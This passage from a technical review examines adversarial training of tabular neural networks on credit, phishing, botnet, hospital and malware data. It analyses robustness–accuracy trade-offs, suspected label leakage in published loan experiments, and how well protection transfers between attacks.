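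The FGSM-trained digit networks of Mądry and colleagues are only a partial example, because they also performed poorly on clean images. Training with PGD can fail in a similar way if its steps are too large. Shaeiri and colleagues trained a digit network at ε = 0.5 that had 80% robust accuracy against the attack used in training. When they gave PGD smaller steps and 1,000 of them, accuracy fell to 30%, and a further variant reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The network's true robust accuracy could not have been 80%, because an attacker at ε = 0.5 can turn every pixel of any image the same grey.

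Nothing in the main tabular results clearly matches this pattern. The closest case is VIME on the credit data, where adversarial training raised robust accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.4%, with clean accuracy at 65.5% after training. Every other adversarially trained network with clean accuracy above 50% has a robust accuracy of at least 32%. Attacking VIME with the PGD settings used in training would show whether it had at least learned to resist that attack.

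### Experiments that would separate the causes

No published experiments appear to establish why training drives TabNet or STG towards a single answer. Simonetto and colleagues varied the attack's strength in testing but don't report varying one part of the training at a time. The table lists experiments that would do so.

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
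| An unlucky run | Repeat the training with ten random seeds | Only a few runs collapse |
| Too large a budget | Train at several values of ε, including 0 | Collapse begins above a certain ε |
| A bad start | Start from weights trained at a smaller ε | The network now works at the full ε |
| Too little capacity | Make the layers wider and change nothing else | Wider networks stop collapsing |
| Class imbalance | Train on equal numbers of critical and other rows | Collapse disappears |
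| Batch normalisation | Recompute the running averages on unchanged training rows | Recall recovers without retraining |
| Masks or gates | Hold them open during training | Collapse disappears |

The run with ε = 0 is a control because it uses the same training program, but the attack can't change the data. If TabNet still collapsed, the cause would have to be something other than altered rows, such as the settings or the way the program forms its batches. A run with random changes of the same size as PGD's would separate the effect of worst-case changes from the effect of changing the data at all.

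The linear mechanism is even easier to check. Anyone with the data can calculate the distance between the class averages and compare it with the training budget. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) provides fast solvers and open code for adversarially trained logistic regression, which could be used to measure how much the weights shrink at that budget.

The batch-normalisation test may be the best one to run first, because a researcher would only need to pass real training rows through the published TabNet networks, update the running averages and measure recall again.

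## How much ordinary accuracy does the protection cost?

Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy very little for three of the five TabularBench architectures. TabTransformer, RLN and VIME lose at most 0.007 of AUC on any of the four main datasets, while STG loses up to 0.030 and TabNet up to 0.066. The loss is usually larger on images, and researchers disagree about whether it is unavoidable. Their explanations are worth testing on tabular data because each predicts a loss in different circumstances.

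### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. Each row has a label y, one strong feature and d weak features. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y in 95% of rows and −y in the rest. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

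With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, and a standard model will rely on it. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2, they can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the sign of the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.2 can't turn the strong feature from 1 into −1, so a model that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

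This limit applies to any model, however sophisticated. In 5% of ordinary rows, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A model with 99% clean accuracy can make mistakes on at most a fifth of those rows, so it must usually follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. After the attack, 95% of rows show the same disagreement, but now the strong feature is right. The model gets at most a fifth of them right, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a model with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p).

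In a table, the strong feature could be a credit bureau's record, which the borrower can't edit, or a 0/1 column that a small attack budget can't flip. The weak features would be columns that each predict little on their own but that the attacker can change together, such as character counts in a web address or packet counts on hundreds of ports. A weak feature that the attacker can't edit causes no conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack.

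The size of the conflict also depends on the budget. Changing 900 features by 0.2 each adds up to an L2 distance of 6, and the benchmark limits L2 distance. If the benchmark's columns, scaled to run from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of the weak features would still be right 99.8% of the time under the published training budget of about 0.016. Training would then do little to reduce a network's reliance on those features. Under CAA's budget of 0.5, their average would be right only 2% of the time.

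### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} = R_{\mathrm{nat}} + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

Natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary.

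The paper that introduced the TRADES training method gives an example with one feature that runs from 0 to 1 and a label that alternates between stripes of width ε. A model that follows the stripes makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so an attack that can shift inputs by ε makes the model wrong every time. A model that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack, which is the best possible result under attack. TRADES has a setting that moves the trained model between these two extremes.

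Tables can contain stripes like these. For example, neighbouring network port numbers can belong to unrelated services. If a researcher stores the port as an ordinary number and scales its range from 65,535 down to 1, a budget of 0.016 covers about 1,000 ports.

Natural error and boundary error can fall together, so the split itself doesn't imply a trade-off. On bad loans, adversarial training lowers RLN's natural error from 31.7% to 30.5% and its boundary error under CAA from 68.3% to 6.5%. On the same data, it lowers STG's boundary error from 12.8% to 3.5% but raises its natural error from 33.6% to 84.4%.

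### Too little data

Both of those examples would have a trade-off even with unlimited data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training can also lower ordinary accuracy when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists, because the training set is too small to identify that model.

Adding a correctly scored row to the training set can make a model less accurate on ordinary rows. Suppose the correct score of a row is 1 times its first feature, 0 times its second and some weight times its third. The training set has one row, (0, 0, 1), which determines the third weight. Many values of the other two weights fit, and the training method picks the smallest, 0 and 0. If the row (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct score of 1, the smallest weights that fit become 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight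 has improved, but the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong. This raises the average error if the second feature varies much more than the first. With variances of 1 and 4, the average squared error on ordinary rows rises from 1 to 1.25.

Enough varied rows would determine every weight, and adversarial training would then no longer reduce clean accuracy. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and standard training shrank as the training set grew. They also used a standard model to label 500,000 unlabelled images and added them to the training set. Clean accuracy after adversarial training rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%.

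Tsipras and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, and lowered it when they were plentiful. The two findings may apply to different amounts of training data. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which, against a weak attacker, the gap first widens as data is added and then closes.

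The tabular results give the finite-data explanation little support. The credit training set has 915,000 loans and the phishing set fewer than 9,000 addresses, yet STG and TabNet lose more AUC on the credit data. A proper test would be to train the same network on 10,000, 100,000 and 900,000 loans, because the two datasets differ in more than size.

### Separated classes and unequal classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classification has no built-in conflict between accuracy and robustness. If every example is at least 2r from every example of another class, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate. It is also perfectly robust to attacks that move an input by less than r, because they can't bring the input closer to a wrong class than to its own.

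Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, turning a test image into any training image from another class means changing at least one pixel value by at least 0.220, while attacks are usually limited to changes of 0.031. Handwritten digits of different classes are also far apart. So are house numbers, after the removal of three examples because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of ordinary accuracy to the training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 99.8% accurate on its training images and 83.5% accurate on test images. On house numbers, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised ordinary accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%.

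This argument about images doesn't apply to credit data. Even XGBoost ranks a bad loan as riskier than a good one only 72% of the time, so very similar applicants are probably often in different classes. It isn't known whether phishing addresses or botnet traffic are well separated from legitimate ones, but a nearest-neighbour search could settle it. Even good separation guarantees only that a good model exists, and training may not find it.

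Overlap alone doesn't force a trade-off between protection and ordinary accuracy, however, because the midpoint rule for two equally common bell curves is the best one with or without a small attack. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived the best robust classifiers for bell-curve classes and proved that the trade-off grows when one class is more common than the other.

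Suppose a model predicts bad loans from a single feature with an AUC of 0.72, 20% of loans are bad, and training minimises overall error. The best rule without an attack catches 10% of bad loans. The best rule against an attacker with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations catches about 3.5% when nobody attacks, because an attack would weaken the evidence and so the rule labels more loans as good. The two rules use the same feature and differ only in threshold, so their AUC is identical. If training gives the two classes equal weight, as the benchmark's results suggest, this drop disappears.

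### The cost in AUC

The table shows Simonetto and colleagues' AUC results before and after adversarial training for all 20 combinations without synthetic rows. AUC doesn't depend on the classification threshold.

| Network | Phishing | Credit | Botnet | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 0.981 → 0.974 (−0.007) | 0.717 → 0.711 (−0.006) | 0.979 → 0.985 (+0.006) | 0.874 → 0.869 (−0.005) |
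| RLN | 0.984 → 0.977 (−0.007) | 0.719 → 0.716 (−0.003) | 0.991 → 0.990 (−0.001) | 0.869 → 0.867 (−0.002) |
| VIME | 0.974 → 0.973 (−0.001) | 0.714 → 0.713 (−0.001) | 0.987 → 0.983 (−0.004) | 0.865 → 0.858 (−0.007) |
| STG | 0.973 → 0.949 (−0.024) | 0.709 → 0.679 (−0.030) | 0.988 → 0.986 (−0.002) | 0.866 → 0.865 (−0.001) |
| TabNet | 0.986 → 0.947 (−0.039) | 0.722 → 0.656 (−0.066) | 0.996 → 0.978 (−0.018) | 0.870 → 0.835 (−0.035) |

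RLN's result on the credit data is hard to reconcile with the Tsipras construction. Before adversarial training, CAA could get every bad loan past the network, so the network's decisions depended on features that an attacker can reverse. After training, the network still catches 63.0% of bad loans under attack, and its AUC is only 0.003 lower. If the scores follow bell curves, that loss means catching about five fewer of every 1,000 bad loans at the same false-alarm rate. The features that RLN stopped relying on must have carried little information that the safer ones lacked.

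When AUC is close to 1, a small drop can mean a large relative increase in ranking errors. On the phishing data, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 1.9% to 2.6% for TabTransformer and from 1.4% to 5.3% for TabNet.

With one training run per network, a difference of 0.001 means little, and even TabTransformer's gain of 0.006 on the botnet data could be chance. The runs with synthetic rows provide 36 comparisons for TabTransformer, RLN and VIME on the phishing and credit data, and adversarial training lowers the AUC in every one, by 0.002 to 0.023. The drop is therefore real, and it can exceed 0.007. TabTransformer's AUC on the credit data fell by 0.010 to 0.023 with each of the six kinds of synthetic loans.

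STG's large losses don't recur in these runs. With synthetic rows, STG never loses more than 0.012 on the phishing and credit data. TabNet's AUC rises in 11 of 23 comparisons with synthetic rows, falls in 11 and stays the same in one. TabNet loses AUC on all four original datasets, but its results vary so much between runs that the 0.066 figure is a poor estimate of its typical loss.

Other tabular studies also report small losses in ordinary accuracy. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which covers networks pretrained on many different tables, found that adversarial fine-tuning had little effect on clean performance. But the fine-tuning didn't always improve robustness either, so clean performance may have held up because the fine-tuning did little. On Lending Club data, Niewzwaag and colleagues report that training on a mixture of attacks preserved clean performance.

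### Compared with images

The phishing data allow the fairest comparison with images because the two classes are equally common, which makes overall accuracy meaningful. Adversarial training lowers that accuracy by 0.9 points for TabTransformer, 1.2 for RLN and 0.3 for VIME, compared with 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 in 2017.

Researchers have since reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy on images, but not consistently. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports about 83% clean accuracy for its method. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports 94% for a single network trained on a mixture of budgets, including zero. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, in per cent. The networks and test attacks differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

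| Work | Clean, standard training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 95.2 | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, 2018 | 92.2 | 79.6 | 41.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2020 | 93.8 | 83.5 | 43.5 |
| *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, 2025 | not given | 82.8 | 50.7 |
| *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, 2026 | not given | 94.2 | 48.3 |

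The tabular networks may have lost little clean accuracy more because their adversarial training was mild than because the data were tabular. Simonetto and colleagues left half of each batch unperturbed. Tsipras and colleagues tested the same mixture on images, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Compared with perturbing every example, it raised clean accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% and lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

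Smaller budgets also reduce clean accuracy less. With the half-and-half mixture and an L2 budget of 20/255, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.0%, 0.2 points below standard training. The published tabular budget, 4/255, is a fifth of that, although distances in a table aren't directly comparable to distances in an image. Past a certain point, a larger training budget can also add very little robust accuracy. In the 2025 image study, raising it to 10/255 for part of the training cut one method's clean accuracy from 82.1% to 78.8%, while robust accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. Training the tabular networks at several larger budgets would show where they start to lose more clean accuracy.

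### Do clean and robust accuracy rise together?

Simonetto and colleagues conclude, more optimistically, that networks with higher clean accuracy also tend to have higher robust accuracy after adversarial training. On the credit data, the correlation between the two rises from 0.15 among networks with standard training to 0.76 among adversarially trained ones. It rises from 0.19 to 0.70 on the phishing data, from 0.03 to 0.79 on the hospital data, and from 0.22 to 1 on the botnet data.

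When adversarial training works, nearly all correctly classified rows survive the attack, so robust accuracy is by definition close to clean accuracy. STG trained with Cutmix's synthetic loans has a clean accuracy of 37.6% and a robust accuracy of 36.2%. Trained with CTGAN's, it has 82.0% and 81.2%. The CTGAN version scores higher on both largely because it rejects far more applicants. Its AUC is slightly lower, at 0.700 against 0.703.

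The correlation also depends heavily on whether collapsed networks are included. The paper's main text leaves them out, and dropping the six adversarially trained TabNet networks with an MCC of 0 from the detailed results reproduces the published 0.76.

| Adversarially trained networks, credit data | Correlation of robust accuracy with clean accuracy | Correlation of robust accuracy with AUC |
|---|---|---|
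| All 35 | 0.91 | not calculated |
| 29, without the six collapsed ones | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 27, also without two that catch under 16% of bad loans | 0.56 | −0.37 |

Leaving out the collapsed networks weakens the published correlation, but the two near-failures that remain inflate it. Without them, networks that rank loans better are, if anything, slightly less robust. This negative correlation is weak evidence of a trade-off because it comes from only 27 networks, which share architectures and training data. Still, it doesn't support the idea that choosing the network with the best ordinary performance also secures the most robust one.

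## Does training against one attack protect against others?

Training against one attack sometimes protects against others. Training against PGD made one botnet detector much harder to fool with an evolutionary search that uses no gradients, but retraining on PGD's output gave a malware detector almost no protection. Some of the protection reported for credit models is probably an artefact, because the test attacks seem to have targeted a different model from the one under test.

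### A grid of attacks on loan applications

Niewzwaag and colleagues ran the fullest comparison on credit data. They used a subset of about 396,000 Lending Club loans to train three kinds of model: a logistic regression, a network with three hidden layers and a small transformer. They trained one version of each on ordinary data and five on mixtures of 80% ordinary and 20% altered rows, and tested every version on every attack.

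FGSM and PGD could change each value by at most 0.1, with columns scaled from 0 to 1. DeepFool moves a row towards the nearest decision boundary and stops just past it, so it has no fixed limit. Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen values to their minimum or maximum and isn't aimed at any model. The "mixed" version was trained on all four. The gradient-based attacks changed only numbers that an applicant might misstate: income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance and the share of available credit in use. The noise could also change the loan's purpose and the postcode.

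Each cell gives the AUC for the logistic regression, the network and the transformer, in that order. PGD results are within 0.005 of those for FGSM.

| Training data | Clean test | FGSM test | DeepFool test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.904 / 0.901 / 0.905 | 0.862 / 0.873 / 0.868 | 0.870 / 0.878 / 0.856 | 0.861 / 0.855 / 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.898 / 0.897 / 0.901 | 0.947 / 0.952 / 0.980 | 0.909 / 0.891 / 0.894 | 0.855 / 0.852 / 0.858 |
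| With PGD | 0.898 / 0.895 / 0.902 | 0.948 / 0.954 / 0.976 | 0.910 / 0.895 / 0.911 | 0.855 / 0.854 / 0.861 |
| With DeepFool | 0.901 / 0.900 / 0.903 | 0.918 / 0.888 / 0.894 | 0.904 / 0.901 / 0.907 | 0.858 / 0.853 / 0.864 |
| With noise | 0.903 / 0.898 / 0.904 | 0.864 / 0.863 / 0.864 | 0.861 / 0.872 / 0.853 | 0.863 / 0.873 / 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.900 / 0.899 / 0.903 | 0.929 / 0.912 / 0.979 | 0.906 / 0.898 / 0.917 | 0.858 / 0.867 / 0.875 |

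Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that protection transfers well between FGSM and PGD but poorly from either to noise. They add that a lender who trains against a single attack may overestimate how safe the model is.

The clean AUC of about 0.90 is surprisingly high, given that XGBoost reaches only 0.723 on TabularBench's version of the Lending Club data. This smaller subset may include a column that reveals more about the outcome than a lender would normally know.

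### When an altered row reveals its label

The best results in the table are odd because the model does better under attack than without it. After training with FGSM, the transformer's AUC is 0.901 on unaltered applications and 0.980 on those altered by FGSM. The share of bad loans it catches also rises, from 68.4% to 94.4%. FGSM is therefore a weak attack on this model, since its changes make bad loans easier to detect.

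FGSM, PGD and DeepFool leave the models' accuracy on good loans exactly the same as on clean data. This implies that the attacks altered only the bad loans in the test set, so any trace of manipulation identifies a loan as bad, which researchers call label leakage. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain the high AUCs in much the same way. They say the attacks shift the altered columns by a fixed amount, and the trained model learns to recognise the shift.

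The logistic regression's results point to a further problem, with the test rows themselves. After training with FGSM, the model's recall on bad loans rises from 71.0% without an attack to 86.8% under FGSM, and its AUC rises from 0.898 to 0.947. An FGSM attack on the model itself couldn't raise either figure. As in the lender's model worked through earlier, such an attack always moves a logistic regression's score in the attacker's favour, so no bad loan's risk score can rise, and the good loans' scores don't change. Unless the attack code had a fault, the test rows must come from an attack on some other model, most likely an earlier one. The paper doesn't name the target.

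An example shows how a model can benefit from such a test. Suppose the earlier model's risk score has a weight of −2 on income and +1 on the debt ratio. With ε at 0.1, FGSM raises the income and lowers the debt ratio of every bad loan by 0.1, so the earlier model's score falls by 0.3. A new model trained on these rows is fitted to many bad loans with slightly raised incomes and slightly lowered debt ratios. If it learns weights of +1 and −0.5, the same manipulation raises its score by 0.15. But an attacker who knows the new weights can reverse the manipulation and lower the score by 0.15.

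Online adversarial training, which searches for new altered rows at every weight update, would prevent the model from keeping this shortcut. Once the weights changed sign, the next attack would move the columns the other way, and the new weights would produce a high loss on the altered rows. The results therefore suggest that the researchers built the altered training rows once, from a fixed model, but the paper's description of the method is unclear on this point.

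The apparent transfer between FGSM and PGD may exist only because both attacks produced the same rows. On a logistic regression, the gradient has the same signs for every row, so FGSM shifts every row by the same amounts. PGD takes 40 steps of 0.01, more than enough to reach the same corner of the budget. If the target was a logistic regression, the two attacks therefore produced identical rows, and doing well on both is not evidence of transfer. All the published FGSM and PGD results for the logistic regression are indeed identical to three decimals.

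Niewzwaag and colleagues think DeepFool training produces a more genuine improvement because DeepFool makes only small changes near the boundary. The logistic regression results also contradict this. After DeepFool training, the model's AUC is 0.901 on clean data, 0.904 under DeepFool and 0.918 under FGSM. Neither increase is possible if the attacks target the trained model.

Salt-and-pepper noise is a useful comparison because it alters good and bad loans alike, so whether a row was altered does not reveal its label. Without that leak, training with noise produces no large gains. It raises the AUC on noisy rows by only 0.002 to 0.018, and the AUC stays below its clean value for all three models.

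The same pattern appears in a repeat of the study on loans from Prosper, another lending platform. The network trained with PGD has an AUC of 0.703 on clean applications and 0.822 under PGD. Even the logistic regression trained with DeepFool rises from 0.685 to 0.724 under DeepFool. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to the Lending Club subset.

These tests may still be relevant to a lender if fraudsters keep using a method that worked on last year's model, because a new model trained on their applications can recognise it. But the results provide little evidence about applicants who adapt to the new model. To measure that, the researchers would have to attack each trained model separately and check that the AUC no longer rises.

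### From gradient attacks to evolutionary search

The TabularBench experiments avoid this problem because they run CAA, which combines a gradient attack with an evolutionary search, directly against each trained network. They also test whether protection transfers from one attack to another, since the networks were trained against plain PGD.

VIME on the botnet data is the clearest success. Simonetto and colleagues report that training it against PGD raised its accuracy under CAA from 40.8% to 94.0%. After this training, the evolutionary search got only about four of the roughly 400 botnet rows past the detector, down from more than half.

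Training against a gradient attack helped even though CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA, couldn't fool the standard network at all. This is probably because CAPGD has to satisfy 360 relations between columns, whereas PGD ignores them during training. PGD can push the columns that VIME relies on in harmful directions even if the resulting row could never exist. A network that resists every change within a given distance also resists the valid ones. But this gives no guarantee beyond the training budget, and the test budget was probably about 32 times larger.

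VIME's results on the credit data suggest that how well a gradient attack works in testing is a poor guide to how much gradient-based training will help. The gradient attack cuts the standard network's accuracy from 67.0% to 2.6%, while the evolutionary search alone leaves it at 24.1%. If training helped most against the kind of attack it used, VIME should gain a lot, but its accuracy under CAA rises only to 10.4%.

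### Cheap attacks as training for realistic ones

Realistic attacks can be slow, so training against fast, unrealistic ones would save time if it also protected against the realistic ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether it does, using text, botnet and malware data. PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter one malware record, while an attack that rewrites a working program took 45 seconds.

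The table gives robust accuracy in per cent against the realistic attack in the second column. "Cheap training" used an attack that breaks the rules of the domain, and "realistic training" used the attack in the second column.

| Data | Realistic attack | Standard training | Cheap training | Realistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
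| News articles | TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

On text, training on DeepWordBug, which takes less computation than TextFooler, helped a little. DeepWordBug misspells important words ("pKorly" for "poorly"), while TextFooler replaces them with synonyms. Training on misspellings produced between 12% and 31% of the improvement that training on synonyms did. Training on TextFooler's sentences also protected against PWWS, another synonym attack. On the tweets, it raised accuracy under PWWS from 18.5% to 45.0%, while training on misspellings raised it to 28.0%.

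On botnet traffic, training against PGD worked as well as training against FENCE, a gradient attack that changes one influential column and then adjusts the related ones so that the traffic remains possible. This was true even though none of the rows PGD altered satisfied the known rules, while all of FENCE's did. PGD training also preserved the detectors' AUC better. For the Virut botnet, the AUC was 0.800 after standard training, 0.788 after PGD training and 0.719 after FENCE training.

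However, the three scores of 100% are somewhat suspect. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates. A detector that catches every botnet row has an AUC of at least one minus its false-alarm rate. The PGD-trained Rbot detector has an AUC of 0.635, so if it catches all the Rbot traffic, it must also flag at least 36% of normal traffic. If the 100% instead covers only rows that the detector had already caught, the score doesn't show how many rows that was. FENCE is also a gradient attack, and the VIME results show that a botnet detector can withstand a gradient attack and still fail against an evolutionary search. VIME's 94.0% is therefore better evidence of transfer than the 100% scores.

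On malware, training on examples that took little computation to generate gave almost no protection against AIMED, an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to modify Windows programs and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work. Retraining on 1,500 PGD examples raised accuracy under AIMED by 0.6 points, against 19.0 points for retraining on AIMED's own programs. Retraining on examples from MOEVA, the evolutionary half of CAA, lowered accuracy by 0.5 points even though they all satisfied the known constraints, so valid feature values were evidently not enough. Increasing the number of low-computation examples from 1,500 to 6,000 hardly changed the result.

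This failure doesn't show that Madry-style training fails on malware. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradients for PGD to follow, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD against a separate neural network and added the results to the forest's training data once. The botnet detectors were neural networks trained against fresh attacks for ten epochs. The two cases differ in model type, attack target and training procedure, any of which could explain part of the gap.

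### Why protection transfers in some cases

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain their results by comparing where the attacks move each example. They compared the directions of the low-compute and realistic changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also measured "aggressiveness", the distance an attack moves an example divided by the example's distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class.

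The malware attacks differ on both measures. Their changes have an average cosine similarity of 0.39 to AIMED's, and PGD's aggressiveness is 0.02, compared with 42.26 for AIMED. On the botnet data, the changes made by PGD and FENCE are more alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97. On the Neris data, both attacks also make their largest change to the same column, the number of bytes sent from port 443. If both exploit the same weakness, it makes sense that training on one would protect against the other.

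Direction alone doesn't predict the results, though. The two text attacks have a similarity of 0.89 on film reviews and 0.92 on tweets, as high as for two of the botnets, but the protection was only partial. Dyrmishi and colleagues point to coverage as another factor, because TextFooler's altered sentences are spread more widely than DeepWordBug's. Aggressiveness is a less convincing explanation. On the Neris data, FENCE is about four times as aggressive as PGD, which Dyrmishi and colleagues treat as a small difference. The standard deviations in the malware figures are also probably swapped, since the one reported for AIMED is 0 and the one for MOEVA is 629, although MOEVA's mean is only 0.02. If so, a few extreme programs could account for AIMED's huge average.

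A larger study of Android malware also suggests that overlap matters, but it casts doubt on the value of realistic training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained more than 1,000 models on two descriptions of the same apps. DREBIN has very many yes/no columns that are mostly empty, while RAMDA has fewer and fuller columns.

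They tested the models against two attacks restricted to changes that a working app could contain. The attacker has full knowledge of the detector in PK-Greedy and none in EvadeDroid. For comparison, they also trained against PGD and JSMA, two gradient attacks without that restriction. The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy a neural network gained from each kind of training.

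| Training attack | DREBIN, PK-Greedy test | DREBIN, EvadeDroid test | RAMDA, PK-Greedy test | RAMDA, EvadeDroid test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| PGD | 32.6 | 27.6 | 47.4 | 59.4 |

The attacks could change up to 50 columns in most of these runs. The limit was 80 for EvadeDroid training on DREBIN and 90 for PK-Greedy training on RAMDA.

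On DREBIN, training against PK-Greedy yields a gain of 63.6 points when tested with PK-Greedy, but EvadeDroid still works as well as before, which a test with PK-Greedy alone would miss. Training against JSMA's unrealistic changes gives nearly the same protection against PK-Greedy and far more against EvadeDroid. On RAMDA, training against EvadeDroid protects far better than training against any of the other three attacks, even when the test attack is PK-Greedy. Bostani and colleagues found that the columns EvadeDroid changed during training on RAMDA were often the ones that both attacks targeted in testing.

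An attacker with full knowledge isn't necessarily the most dangerous. In most of the settings with PGD-trained networks on DREBIN, EvadeDroid did more damage than PK-Greedy, the full-knowledge attack. The two attacks make different changes to an app, and knowing the detector's weights doesn't help if the available changes can't exploit them. Similarly, on the botnet data, an evolutionary search that uses only the model's scores succeeds where CAPGD, which uses gradients, fails.

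Bostani and colleagues also dispute the finding that training on more examples doesn't help when the examples take little compute to generate. When they raised the share of malware that PGD or JSMA altered in each epoch from 10% to 100%, their neural networks often became more robust. The two findings are compatible, because the disputed one came from a fixed set of 6,000 examples, while Bostani and colleagues generated new examples in each epoch.

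Individual results in the Android study can be unstable. A decision tree trained against PGD on RAMDA had a robust accuracy under PK-Greedy of 58.1% at a budget of 50 columns, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. The problem doesn't change that much between 50 and 55 columns, so a difference of ten or twenty points between two results may mean little, though the much larger gap between 63.6 and 0.3 is harder to dismiss.

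To compare models that start from different levels, Bostani and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

$$R_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{R_{\mathrm{after}} - R_{\mathrm{before}}}{100 - R_{\mathrm{before}}} \times 100$$

By this measure, VIME's rise from 40.8% to 94.0% on the botnet data closes 90% of the gap, and RLN's smaller rise, from 94.0% to 97.1%, closes 52%. The measure has all the weaknesses of robust accuracy.

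### Attackers with larger budgets

A defence that withstands an attack can also fail against the same attack if the attacker makes larger changes to the input or searches for longer. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues raised CAA's distance budget from 0.5 to 1 and 5, its gradient steps from 10 to 100, and its search generations from 100 to 1,000.

On phishing addresses, the accuracy of the adversarially trained TabNet falls from 91.8% at a distance of 0.5 to 0% at a distance of 5, which is a very large change to a row. If the 63 columns run from 0 to 1, no two rows can be more than about 7.9 apart, and a distance of 5 would let an attacker move 25 columns from one end of their range to the other. Few attackers could change a phishing address that much and still use it. The fall to 0% mainly shows that the attack works, since an attacker with enough freedom should be able to fool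 any detector that doesn't flag everything.

It also helps explain TabNet's score at the smaller budget. This network flags about 59% of legitimate addresses, so an attacker has to find one of the relatively few regions that it classifies as safe. CAA rarely reaches one within a distance of 0.5, but does so every time within a distance of 5.

The best TabNet trained with both PGD and synthetic addresses keeps more than 40% accuracy at a distance of 5. Simonetto and colleagues present this as greater robustness. It could equally mean that the network flags almost every address, or that CAA missed changes that would have fooled the network, as it did for TabTransformer on the credit data. The network's false-alarm rate would help distinguish these explanations.

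The attack budget that matters most depends on the data. On botnet traffic, a longer evolutionary search breaks RLN and VIME models that had standard training. Simonetto and colleagues found that allowing a larger distance (ε) made little difference there, and adding gradient steps made none. A test that varied only ε would therefore have made RLN look almost invulnerable.

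## Do the results carry over to other kinds of tabular model?

Adversarial training can protect other kinds of tabular model, but usually in a modified form. Tabular foundation models, which predict from labelled example rows, gain little when training changes their weights and much more when it changes the example rows. Decision trees lack the gradients that PGD needs, but they can use column representations that a neural network learned under attack. Results from another dataset and another research group are mixed for the five TabularBench architectures.

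### Plain networks and newer transformers

In a 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues retrained plain neural networks on valid adversarial rows and attacked them again with MOEVA, the evolutionary half of CAA. Retraining cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.8% on the botnet data, but only from 97.5% to 85.2% on the credit data. RLN and TabTransformer later did far better on Lending Club loans, but those networks were also trained differently, so the plain architecture may not explain the weaker result. Success rates also don't count false alarms.

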